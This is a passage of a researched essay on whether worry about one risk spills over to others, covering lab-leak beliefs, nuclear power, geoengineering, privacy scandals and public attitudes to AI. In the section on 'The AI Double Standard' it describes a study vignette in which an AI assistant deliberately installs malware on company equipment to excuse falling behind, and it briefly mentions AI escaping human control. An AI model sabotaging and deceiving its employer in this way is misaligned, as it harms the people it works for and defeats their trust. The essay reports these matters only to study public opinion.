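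There is little direct evidence on whether believing that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak makes people worry more about engineered pandemics. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either a balanced account of the evidence for a leak or an account of a natural origin, then ask both groups about their trust in scientists, worry about engineered viruses and support for limits on research. If support for limits rose only among people who lost trust, distrust would be the likelier cause, but if it rose equally among people who still trusted scientists, the likelier cause would be fear of the hazard.

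### Fear of worse pandemics

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an executive order called *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread, until officials had written a stricter policy. It also ended funding for such research in China and other countries whose oversight the government considered inadequate. The White House cited the possible laboratory origin of COVID-19 as a reason, so in this sense the pandemic led to action meant to prevent a worse one.

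But in the same month the government revoked Moderna's bird flu contract. A government that mainly feared the next pandemic would probably restrict dangerous experiments and keep paying for vaccines. Distrust of the scientific establishment explains both decisions more easily, because the same community of scientists, companies and agencies did the research and developed the vaccines. Officials may also have had separate reasons for each decision, such as their stated doubts about whether mRNA vaccines work.

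Among the public, fear of COVID-19 seems to have extended only to the most similar diseases. The Finns surveyed took influenza more seriously during the pandemic, but not measles, which is also contagious and sometimes fatal. None of these surveys asked about an engineered virus that nobody has seen, but if the fear did not extend to measles, there is little reason to assume that it extended to such a virus.

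Distrust probably spread further than fear of the disease, at least in the United States, but mainly to things that people associated with the same institutions or the same political party. It reached influenza vaccines, school vaccine requirements and vaccines still in development. Viskupič and Wiltse cite research in which people who had not received a COVID-19 vaccine were less likely to vaccinate their pets. Some of this pattern probably reflects older distrust of medicine rather than spillover. *Decrease in Overall Vaccine Hesitancy in College Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that American students' attitudes to vaccines were related to their trust in medicine and the drug industry, but found no detectable relationship with their trust in government.

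## Climate change, nuclear power and geoengineering

Many Americans who refused a COVID-19 vaccine feared it more than the disease, and some remedies for climate change also frighten people. Nuclear power emits very little carbon dioxide, but many people associate it with accidents and radioactive waste. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, but nobody knows all the side effects it would have. Worry about the climate could make people more open to such technologies. Hearing about them could also make people less willing to cut emissions.

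### Reluctant acceptance of nuclear power

In 2002, researchers asked focus groups to weigh the risks of climate change against those of radioactive waste. Many participants decided that new reactors were the lesser of two evils, a view the researchers called "reluctant acceptance". In 2005, most British nuclear power stations were due to close within twenty years, and some government advisers were presenting new ones as a way to limit climate change.

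*Public Perceptions of Nuclear Power, Climate Change and Energy Options in Britain* (Poortinga, Pidgeon and Lorenzoni, 2006) surveyed 1,491 people in their homes and found that 54% would accept new nuclear stations if these would help to tackle climate change. When a question about replacing the old stations did not mention the climate, only 33% were in favour and 43% were opposed. Asked to pick up to three of the best ways to tackle climate change, 14% chose expanding nuclear power. If renewable and nuclear energy cost the same, 77% would prefer renewables and 8% nuclear. A later article on the survey, *Climate change or nuclear power-No thanks!*, describes the public's acceptance as "highly conditional".

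The wording of the questions, rather than worry about the climate, could account for much of the gap between 54% and 33%. The question that produced the 54% figure asked people to suppose that new reactors would help, but only 37% of them believed that nuclear power could help prevent climate change. Slightly more, 39%, thought that nuclear power causes climate change, a mistake that may also have contributed to the rise in German climate concern after Fukushima. Someone who believes this can accept new reactors on the condition that they would help and still oppose any actual proposal to build one.

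The survey also contained an experiment. Interviewers read 812 participants an argument that new reactors would help prevent climate change, followed by an argument that energy efficiency and renewables could do so instead. The other 679 heard neither. Everyone then responded to the same twelve statements. Among those who had heard the arguments, 55% would accept new stations to tackle climate change, compared with 53% of the others. The arguments did seem to persuade some people that it is better to put up with reactors than to suffer the effects of a warmer climate (44% agreed, against 38% of the others). But only two of the twelve differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or more about one time in eight if the answers were independent.

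This was a mild test, because participants heard an argument on each side and had already answered many questions about climate change and nuclear power. Those earlier questions evidently did not make reactors seem safer either. When interviewers asked again at the end whether the risks of nuclear power outweighed its benefits, the results were almost the same as the first time.

Three British studies by Jones and Eiser were similarly inconclusive. Participants used an "electricity calculator" to choose between nuclear power and four other energy sources. Presenting nuclear power as a response to climate change appeared to increase its share in one study, but the results of the other two contradicted this.

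*Nuclear power, climate change and energy security* (Corner, Venables and colleagues, 2011) reports a national survey of 1,822 people. Those who were more concerned about climate change were generally less likely to favour nuclear power. But they were more supportive on questions that let people say they would accept nuclear power under certain conditions even though they disliked it.

Environmental values probably explain the general pattern, since people who hold them strongly tend both to worry about the climate and to dislike reactors. *Climate concerned but anti-nuclear*, a survey of 4,048 people in France, Germany, Norway and the UK, is named after this combination. The reversal suggests that many of these people consider climate change the worse danger, but it does not show that worrying about the climate reduced anyone's fear of reactors. People who care most about the climate are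 also the most likely to agree to something on the condition that it helps the climate.

### Support for nuclear power since 2005

Pidgeon and his colleagues warned in 2008 that a major nuclear accident anywhere in the world could change British opinion dramatically. The Fukushima accident in 2011 tested this prediction. The table shows results from *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power and Climate Change in Britain* (Poortinga, Pidgeon and colleagues, 2014).

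| Share of Britons who | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Think the world's climate is changing | 91% | 72% |
| Would accept new nuclear stations if they helped to tackle climate change | 54% | 47% |
| Support nuclear power overall | 26% | 32% |
| Oppose nuclear power overall | 37% | 29% |
| Are fairly or very concerned about nuclear power | 58% | 47% |

The predicted collapse in British support for nuclear power after the Fukushima accident did not happen. In August 2011, five months after the accident, 54% of Britons would accept new reactors to help tackle climate change. The share had fallen to 47% a year later, which may have had as much to do with growing doubts about climate change as with Fukushima. Part of the fall in concern about nuclear power came from a rise in the share who gave no opinion on that question, from 3% to 10%.

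Overall support for nuclear power rose over the same years that belief in climate change fell. If people had supported reactors mainly because they worried about the climate, support should have fallen too. The pattern has since recurred. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ, 2026) found that 44% of people in the UK supported nuclear energy in late 2025, up from 37% in 2021, while 11% opposed it. Over almost the same period, the share concerned about climate change fell from 85% to 77%, according to a summary of the department's survey by the trade body FETA (*Latest DESNZ Public Attitudes Tracker results published*).

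Other reasons probably mattered more. In a June 2026 poll reported in the Nuclear Industry Association's *Britons see nuclear as the best generator of jobs*, 43% of respondents named nuclear power as the most important energy source for "keeping the lights on", and 36% said it would do the most for jobs and investment. An industry poll's choice of questions may favour nuclear power, but in DESNZ's survey, too, more people agreed that nuclear energy is reliable (51%) than that it will help combat climate change (45%) or that it is safe (35%). Many people evidently see nuclear power as useful without being convinced that it is safe, much as the focus groups did in 2002.

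### Does hearing about geoengineering weaken climate action?

The most discussed form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles could cool the planet quickly but would not remove carbon dioxide. Critics fear that people who hear of such a remedy will see less need to cut emissions. This effect is called moral hazard, a term from insurance for the tendency of insured people to take fewer precautions. It would be an unusual kind of crowding out, because hope for a remedy, rather than a new worry, would reduce support for action.

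Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, were the first to test this prediction on individuals. In a field experiment in Germany with more than 650 participants, they told some participants about aerosol injection and then gave everyone a chance to spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had learned about aerosol injection did more to reduce emissions than those who had not. In the version published in 2016, Merk and colleagues suggest that they did so because they saw aerosol injection as a threat, which would give them a reason to try to make it unnecessary.

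The same thing may happen with support for policies. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked Americans how they would vote in a referendum on a national carbon tax, after telling some of them about solar geoengineering. Those who were told about it were significantly more likely to support the tax. The vote was hypothetical, so supporting the tax cost nothing, but this was true of both groups and can't explain the difference.

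Some of these increases may have a simpler explanation. Any text about cooling the planet reminds readers that it is warming, and the reminder alone may encourage them to act. Comparing geoengineering messages with ordinary climate messages removes this problem. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* reports such a comparison on Facebook, with about 340,000 people. People who saw geoengineering messages were mostly about as willing to support a large American environmental charity as people who saw ordinary climate messages. The exceptions were messages with an extreme framing or from an extreme messenger. Reacting to a Facebook post takes little thought, so the study could have missed an effect on people who had considered the subject carefully, but a sample this large should have revealed a strong general tendency to relax.

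Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, proposed that geoengineering could even make warnings about the climate more persuasive. Kahan's earlier work on nanotechnology had suggested that people dismiss evidence of a danger when it seems to justify policies they dislike. If so, people who value free enterprise should accept climate science more easily when the proposed remedy relies on human ingenuity instead of limits on industry. The researchers tested this on 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. Each participant read a news article that called for tighter limits on carbon dioxide, one that called for research on geoengineering, or one on an unrelated subject, and then judged a study about climate change. People with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed less about whether the study was valid if they had read about geoengineering.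 Those who read about geoengineering were also slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group, which again contradicts the moral hazard prediction.

Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the article participants read misdescribed what experts think of geoengineering. This doesn't invalidate the comparison between the groups, since participants had no reason to doubt the article, but it does limit the comparison's practical use. An accurate article would have to say that many scientists regard geoengineering as a risky last resort, which might appeal less to readers who value free enterprise.

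All these studies tested ordinary people who had just heard of geoengineering, and they give little reason to expect that such people will become less concerned about climate change. They do not test whether a government or an oil company would use the prospect of geoengineering as an excuse to delay cutting emissions. Politicians and executives have more to gain from delay than the participants did, and a society could put off action even if learning about geoengineering made every voter more concerned.

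### Bans in American states

Americans have turned against geoengineering for reasons that have little to do with moral hazard. *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering* (2022) reports a survey experiment in which most people knew little about the subject and opinion on it was not yet politicised. Negative messages about geoengineering research affected support for it more than equally forceful positive ones did, so it was easy to turn people against a technology that was unfamiliar and had few committed supporters.

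In 2024 Tennessee banned the release of substances into the air to change the weather, the temperature or the intensity of sunlight. Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. Florida made violations a felony, with fines of up to 100,000 dollars, and told officials to set up a way for residents to report suspected cases. No one was carrying out large-scale solar geoengineering at the time.

Some supporters of the bans were thinking of "chemtrails". According to this conspiracy theory, the white trails behind aircraft, which are really ice crystals, contain chemicals that governments are secretly spraying on the population. In *Solar geoengineering and the chemtrails conspiracy on social media* (2017), Dustin Tingley and Gernot Wagner reported a 2016 survey in which about 10% of Americans called the theory completely true and a further 20 to 30% called it somewhat true. They also found that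 conspiracy theories accounted for about 60% of what people wrote about geoengineering on social media.

The chemtrail theory dates from the 1990s, when hardly anyone outside a few research groups had heard of solar geoengineering, so geoengineering proposals cannot have created it. But they may have helped turn an old suspicion into law. Tennessee's bill cited possible federal experiments over the state, and a believer could take scientists' public discussion of spraying particles as an admission that it was already happening. The bans are a backlash only to the extent that the proposals turned people against geoengineering, rather than giving them a way to act on a distrust of government they already had.

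Party politics also seems to have mattered. Tingley and Wagner found no clear difference between the parties in belief in chemtrails, yet Republicans controlled the legislature in all three states. Their role would have been hard to predict from the experiment by Kahan and colleagues, in which geoengineering made climate science more acceptable to people who dislike regulation. The article in that experiment presented geoengineering as an achievement of human ingenuity, while the campaign for the bans presented it as something the authorities do to people without asking, which is likely to repel the same readers.

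### Small measures and large ones

Geoengineering does not make people complacent, perhaps because it frightens many of them. A cheap and harmless remedy might be more likely to make them complacent. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), the behavioural researchers Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein studied a "nudge", a small change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose. Their nudge would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out, and would reduce emissions far less than a carbon tax.

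In one experiment, 70.3% of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only policy on offer. When they could also choose a nudge, either alone or with the tax, far fewer supported the tax, even counting those who chose both. The effect appeared across six experiments, including one with people involved in making policy.

Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope that they could deal with climate change without much cost. They tested this by correcting the false impression. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax if participants learned how little the nudge would do, or if they learned that the government could use the revenue to reduce other taxes.

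Because the correction worked, a limited capacity for worry is an unlikely explanation. If the nudge had used up people's concern, a sentence about other taxes would not have restored it. The participants seem to have reasoned sensibly from a wrong estimate, since people who think a painless measure will be enough have little reason to support a painful one. Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory when concern about the climate fell after Germany's nuclear phase-out, or when fear of nuclear war faded after the test ban.

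Hagmann and colleagues let participants choose the nudge, whereas Cherry and colleagues only told people that geoengineering exists. This difference could also explain why the nudge weakened support for a carbon tax and geoengineering did not. Voters who could choose geoengineering might drop the tax too. Researchers could test this by offering both policies together and describing geoengineering as cheap and safe to some people and as dangerous to others. If false hope is what weakens support for the tax, support should fall mainly among people told that geoengineering is cheap and safe.

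Weber's single action bias predicts that a person who starts recycling will then be less willing to support a carbon tax. Recycling might instead make people more willing, by leading them to think of themselves as environmentalists. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined experiments in which researchers encouraged one environmentally friendly behaviour and measured the effect on another. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

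| What the researchers measured | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Intention to do something else for the environment | +0.17 |
| Actually doing something else | −0.03 |
| Support for environmental policy | −0.01 |

An effect of 0.17 is small. The average person who had received encouragement had stronger intentions than about 57% of those who had not. The other two averages are close to zero, so people intended to do more but on the whole did not. A study that measured only intentions would have found a spillover but missed that it hardly reached behaviour.

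An average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. Maki and colleagues found that one behaviour was most likely to encourage another when the two were similar and when the researchers had appealed to people's own motives. Similarity also seemed to matter for worry in Germany after Fukushima. Recycling and voting for a tax share little besides their purpose, which may be why the average effect on policy support was so small. The nudge experiments do not contradict this result, because their participants did nothing for the environment beforehand. They gave up the tax because they believed an easier policy would work, not because they felt they had already done enough.

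### Policy bundles

Campaigners have tried to overcome resistance to costly climate policies by combining them with policies that people want for other reasons, a strategy called issue linkage. The best-known American example is the Green New Deal, which combined emissions cuts with measures to reduce economic inequality. In the essay collection *Vision 2020*, Stokes and Mildenberger (2020) argued that opponents will always portray climate policy as harmful to people on low incomes, and that issue linkage is a good response.

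Their argument draws on experiments they conducted with the political scientist Parrish Bergquist. According to Auburn University, a representative sample of 2,476 Americans judged packages assembled from 40 climate, social and economic policies. The experiments used a conjoint design, which varies the contents of each package at random so that researchers can estimate how much each policy raises or lowers support for the whole package. Affordable housing, a $15 hourly minimum wage and a job guarantee all made packages more popular. So did clean energy standards, whichever technologies they included.

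Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* found that support was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for climate packages with a job guarantee, retraining for fossil-fuel workers or unionised clean-energy jobs than for packages with no economic policy. The social and economic additions raised support especially among people of colour. Stokes and Mildenberger write that combining policies increased support even among Republicans.

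These gains do not show that anyone became more worried about the climate or thought better of climate policy. A voter who is indifferent to a clean energy law but strongly favours a higher minimum wage will prefer a package containing both to the energy law alone, without changing her opinion of the energy law. This difference may not matter to a legislature that must vote on the whole package. It matters if opponents later split the package, because the energy law will then lose the support that the minimum wage attracted.

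Bundling climate policies with other measures can also reduce support for them. In UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*, 2,521 American adults gave their opinion of four climate policies, all based on real laws or proposals. Some people saw a climate policy alone, while others saw it combined with infrastructure spending, economic redistribution, a social justice measure (such as race and gender quotas for infrastructure contracts) or a pause in new environmental regulations. Climate policies became less popular when combined with a pause in regulations, which might have been expected to attract conservatives, or with social justice measures, which might have been expected to attract the left.

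The two sets of results are compatible if support depends mostly on how people feel about the addition. Higher wages and affordable housing appeal to many voters, while quotas and a halt to environmental rules each have determined opponents. People who support the climate policy but detest the addition may reject both, and those the addition was meant to win over may still dislike the climate policy too much to accept it.

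## Privacy scandals and trust in other digital technologies

In the big privacy scandals of the 2010s, governments and companies had already taken people's data without telling them, often through services those people used every day. Many people's worries about nuclear power and geoengineering, by contrast, are about harm that might happen in the future. If a concrete harm readily makes people wary of a whole class of technology, the privacy scandals should have made them wary of digital technology in general. The scandals probably also made many people angry rather than afraid, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether anger raises or lowers other worries.

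### The Snowden disclosures

On 6 June 2013, newspapers began publishing details of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which its former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. Under a programme called PRISM, the agency obtained data from large American internet companies, including Microsoft. The disclosures gave people a reason to distrust both the state and the companies.

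*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) compared what internet users did in the 30 weeks after Snowden's revelations with what they did in the three weeks before. The table shows some of the results.

| Measure | Largest early rise | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy | 23% | Back to normal by the second week |
| Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance | 75% | Back to normal by the fifth week |
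| Visitors to web pages about privacy | 4% | Fell below the earlier level, by up to 13% |
| American users of Tor, which hides a user's location and browsing | 10% | Higher only in weeks three to five |
| Visits to Microsoft's privacy statement | 12% | Still higher after 30 weeks |

Even the lasting rise in visits to Microsoft's privacy statement may be seasonal, as there were no comparable figures for the previous year to rule this out. On Microsoft's search engine, Bing, the share of users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week. By comparison, when Prince George was born that July, the share searching for the royal baby rose by 1.5 percentage points in a day.

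Fading news coverage can't explain this loss of interest, because new web pages that mentioned Snowden were 18 times as common at the end of the 30 weeks as on 6 June. It may, however, explain why several worries declined in Japan between 2008 and 2012. Searches for "privacy" rose later, by 0.03 and 0.05 points, in weeks when the media reported that Facebook and Google had removed privacy features. People may react more to a change in a service they use than to surveillance they can't see.

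Searches and page views measure attention, but people can worry about surveillance without looking it up. Schneier on Security's *Survey of Americans' Privacy Habits Post-Snowden* quotes a survey in which 52% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about government surveillance and 46% were not. A single survey can't show how much of this concern Snowden's disclosures caused.

In the same survey, Pew Research Center (2015) found that 22% of adults said they had changed how they used email, search engines, phones or similar technology at least somewhat. Among the 87% who had heard of the surveillance programmes, 34% said they had taken at least one step to hide information from the government, and 25% had started using more complex passwords. But some respondents said they had changed their passwords because criminals had hacked retailers, not because of the NSA.

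People may also have overstated what they did. Of those who had heard of the programmes, 2% said they had since used anonymity software such as Tor, equivalent to about 4 million American adults. Preibusch's figures imply that Tor had only about 150,000 American users in the summer of 2013. Some respondents may instead have tried such software once and given up.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the NSA disclosures. According to Priceonomics, people outside the United States searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "gender reassignment", but Americans did not. Because the NSA was supposed to be looking for terrorists, users abroad may have become more worried about privacy in general. They may also have feared that a foreign government could use embarrassing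 information against them, which would still be a worry about surveillance.

Wikipedia's readers reacted for longer. Before June 2013, 48 English-language articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, averaged a combined 2.78 million views a month. From then until August 2014 they averaged 2.25 million, or 19% fewer. Part of this fall was not specific to terrorism, because traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole dropped by about 15% in June 2013. But overall traffic then grew again, while views of the terrorism articles, excluding the one on Hamas, kept declining. The Hamas article was excluded because it attracts huge numbers of readers during wars. Articles on domestic security agencies, which readers had less reason to avoid, showed no such lasting decline.

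The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have made the terrorism articles unusually popular just before Snowden's disclosures. That could explain some of the sudden fall, but it doesn't easily explain a decline that lasted more than a year. Fear of surveillance is a plausible cause, but it would be fear of the hazard Snowden had revealed, not of digital technology in general.

### The Cambridge Analytica affair

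In March 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. In a survey that Fortune (2018) reported the next month, 17% of respondents said they had deleted Facebook from their phones, and 15% said the company could do nothing to regain their trust.

By early June, 42% of American Facebook users told Pew Research Center that they had taken a break from the site within the past year, and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phones. These figures probably exaggerate the scandal's effect, because that year began about nine months before the news broke. Disapproving of a company also evidently does not always make people stop using its product. Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to have taken a break or deleted the app, although the vast majority of Republicans thought that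 social platforms censored political speech.

Measured activity on Facebook also fell. Hern (2019), in *Facebook Usage Falling After Privacy Scandals, Data Suggests*, reported data from the analytics firm Mixpanel showing that likes, shares, posts and other actions dropped by more than 10% within a month of April 2018, recovered a little over the summer, and were down by almost 20% in June 2019. Facebook said usage was still growing by other measures. Some people may have kept reading but posted less, and others may have moved to newer services for reasons unrelated to privacy.

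The effect on opinion lasted at least several months. Consumer Reports surveyed Americans in May 2018 and January 2019 and concluded that trust in Facebook had clearly declined since the scandal. In January, nearly 25% of account holders were very or extremely concerned about how much personal information the company collected, while 63% said it should not be allowed to collect data about them when they were not on Facebook. Many people thus objected to off-Facebook data collection without being very worried about how much the company collected.

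The best sign of wider concern is a rise in support for regulation. The Mercury News' *Survey finds public trust in Facebook plummeted after Cambridge Analytical scandal* (2018) reports that 40% of respondents in 2017 wanted the government to regulate "Facebook and other internet platforms" to protect privacy, and 54% did after the scandal. This may mean that concern spread from Facebook to its competitors. But the question named Facebook first, so some respondents may have been thinking only of Facebook. It also measured support for a policy rather than worry.

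All these questions were about personal data on the internet. Even if concern spread from Facebook to other platforms, those platforms are very similar services that earn money in much the same way. These surveys don't show whether concern also spread to medical software or self-driving cars.

### Resignation

Repeated scandals could also lead people to believe that nothing can be done. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control the information that companies and other digital entities have about them but feel unable to. They consider this a rational response to corporate surveillance, and argue that routine corporate practices encourage the feeling of helplessness. For example, someone who must accept a long privacy policy before using a service may reasonably conclude that reading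 it is pointless.

Resignation can look like crowding out, because in both cases people do less about a risk. But crowding out requires another risk to displace the first. A resigned person may be as worried about privacy as ever, and may have no larger worry, but doesn't expect any action to help. If another crisis has crowded out privacy, people may return to it when the crisis passes, but resigned people need some evidence that acting works, such as a law that a company visibly obeys.

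Suppose the mother whose baby monitor leaked recordings does nothing when a second company leaks her medical records. To find out why, a researcher would have to ask how worried she is about privacy, whether anything else now worries her more, and whether she thinks she could protect herself. If she is still very worried about privacy but sees no way to protect herself, resignation is the better explanation.

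Pew's 2015 survey shows why inaction alone is poor evidence of resignation. Of those who had heard of the surveillance programmes, 54% thought it would be difficult to find tools for more privacy online, which fits resignation. But some people who had changed nothing said the government would have no interest in them, and one admitted to forgetting about the monitoring. About two in five had never heard of tools such as Tor. These people were unworried or unaware of what they could do, rather than resigned.

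Draper and Turow offer a theoretical framework and don't measure whether each new scandal makes people more resigned. *Data disaffection* (Grover, Widera and Ananny, 2025) extends the idea by examining how shared feelings lead people and institutions to accept data accumulation as inevitable. Neither article establishes that resignation about data spreads to other technologies. It could spread without any change in worry if people who have given up on controlling their data also assume that nobody can control AI. But the reactions to *The Day After* suggest that helplessness doesn't always stop people from wanting to act.

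### Holding one algorithm's failure against another

Experiments provide the comparison group that nationwide scandals lack. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants to test whether people hold one algorithm's mistake against other algorithms more than they hold one official's mistake against other officials.

In one study, participants read about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half of them read that an algorithm had decided this, and the other half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The table shows the average ratings in this and similar studies.

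| Failure and participants | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments, 300 people representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Unemployment fraud checks, 202 people with technology backgrounds | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, 403 online workers: no further information | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same study: told that the algorithms or people had little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

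Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as all alike. In a further study, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than human officials are, and this statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures. Scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI made no detectable difference. The gap nearly disappeared when participants learned that the algorithms had little in common and were built by different contractors (last row of the table).

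Everyone in these comparisons read about a failure, so the ratings don't show how much the failure changed anyone's opinion. People may already have thought algorithms were more error-prone. In some of the studies, Longoni and colleagues tried to give everyone the same expectation by telling them that 35 to 40% of such calculations were wrong. Describing the algorithms as different also changed the ratings, which counts against a fixed dislike of algorithms, because that dislike should have persisted despite the description.

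Human oversight also removed the gap. People who had read about an algorithm's failure rated the chance of error at 5.39 for another algorithm working alone but 4.30 for one that assisted a human official. Longoni and colleagues think that adding a person stops people from seeing the system as part of an alien group. Participants may instead have expected the official to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

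Such judgments could affect what people do. Parents read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person, then rated how likely they were to apply for family benefits calculated by the same kind of decision-maker. Those in the algorithm group said they were less likely to apply, averaging 3.97, compared with 2.93 in the other group, on a scale where 7 meant they were unlikely to apply.

### Judging all AIs by one

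*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included the comparison that the government studies lacked. Participants read about an assistant, either an AI or a human, at a company with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to create an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others like it, were to do various wrong things, such as disobeying orders by breaking the law.

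In the first experiment, 720 people answered questions about chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group. In the second, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 people answered questions about AIs or humans in general. The table shows how much higher the ratings of wrongdoing were, on a scale from 1 to 7, among people who had read about the sabotage. The transfer ratio is the rise in the group's rating divided by the rise in the individual's.

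| Who misbehaved | Group judged | Rise for the individual | Rise for the group | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistant | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 0.63 |
| Human assistant | Human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| AI called Ezal | AIs in general | 2.79 | 1.10 | 0.39 |
| Human called Ezal | Humans in general | 2.88 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Sabotage by one AI lowered people's opinion of all AIs, while sabotage by one human hardly changed their opinion of humanity. In the first experiment, Manoli and colleagues found no significant difference between the changes in participants' opinions of the two groups. But participants' opinion of the individual chatbot changed less than their opinion of the individual human, so a larger share of the change carried over to other chatbots.

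A bad mood is unlikely to explain the results, because a story that merely made people gloomy should have lowered their opinion of both AIs and humans. Participants in the second experiment rated both groups, whichever kind of assistant they had read about, and the results held up in an analysis that accounted for both sets of ratings.

The title's "double standard" refers to how easily opinion changed, not to which group people thought worse of. Participants who read about the AI's sabotage rated AIs in general at 3.61 for likelihood of doing wrong, lower than the 4.15 that participants who read about the human's sabotage gave humans. Most people have known hundreds of humans and only a few AIs, so they can reasonably infer more about AIs from one bad example than they can about humans. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) also notes that current AI systems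 share an underlying technology, machine learning. But separate government agencies often use systems from different suppliers, so an error in one system may reveal little about another.

People also generalise across an AI's tasks. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people lost too much confidence in an AI when it failed at something easy for humans. They assumed the task was easy for the AI too, so they took the failure as a sign of poor performance overall.

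Manoli and colleagues excluded about a fifth of their participants, many of whom failed to identify whether the assistant was an AI or a human. The remaining participants may have read more carefully than most people read the news. They gave their ratings right after reading the story, so the experiments can't show how long the effect lasts. The interest in privacy that followed Snowden's disclosures mostly faded within weeks.

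### Do people who worry about privacy also worry about AI?

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. They asked how worried people were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), about eight possible outcomes of AI, including losing one's job, over-policing and robots becoming conscious. Just over half were very or extremely worried that AI-generated calls or messages would trick people into giving up personal information such as social security numbers. Only false information in elections worried people more.

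People who worried about one of these outcomes tended to worry about the others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers go together, was 0.87 for the eight answers. If all pairs of answers were about equally related, any two would have a correlation of roughly 0.46. Distrust alone produced a similar correlation in the invented example of data leaks and AI catastrophe.

The survey found several possible common causes of these worries. People were more worried if they thought scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI, and less worried if they were optimistic about science or had used tools such as ChatGPT. Answering eight questions in a row on the same scale could also have made people's answers more alike. Palm and colleagues questioned people only once, so they can't show whether worry about personal data caused any of the other worries.

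The survey also didn't measure worry about catastrophic risk. The closest question was about robots becoming conscious, but a conscious robot wouldn't necessarily harm anyone, and an AI could escape human control without being conscious.

One of the studies by Longoni and colleagues connects unease about surveillance with judgments of AI more directly. They measured 400 people's discomfort with new technology using five statements, including one that it makes spying too easy for governments and companies. The more uncomfortable people were, the more an algorithm's failure made them expect other algorithms to fail, compared with people who read about a human failure. The other four statements were about things like breakdowns and safety, so the result may have little to do with privacy. The researchers also measured people's existing discomfort without manipulating it.

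These gaps are typical of the field. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025. Nearly 60% used surveys and only 12% used survey experiments. Almost none of the empirical work dealt with artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks. No 2026 survey appears to have tracked the same people's worries about both privacy and AI catastrophe over time.

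The experiment by Manoli and colleagues could be adapted to test whether concern about privacy spills over into concern about losing control of AI. Some participants would read about an AI assistant that leaks customers' private messages, and others about one that handles them properly. Both groups would then say how worried they are about other assistants leaking data and about advanced AI escaping human control. If the first group were more worried only about leaks, people would be assuming that other AIs are careless too, but not that any of them could become uncontrollable.

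## Present AI harms and AI catastrophe

People who worry that AI will expose their personal data tend to worry about its other effects too, but surveys have not shown whether one worry causes another. Experiments provide better evidence on a related dispute. Critics say that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Some campaigners hope that alarm about lost jobs or harm to children will lead the public to demand protection from catastrophe too.

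Present AI harms and AI catastrophe can overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 10% for inequality and unemployment, for environmental harm, and for weapons and cyberattacks, even if companies and governments took practical precautions. But the study counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above 100 billion dollars as catastrophic, so an outcome could qualify without threatening humanity. Someone who fears mass unemployment may therefore already fear something that experts call a catastrophe, without their concern having spread from one harm to another.

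### The distraction hypothesis

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Leading scientists and the heads of several large AI companies signed it.

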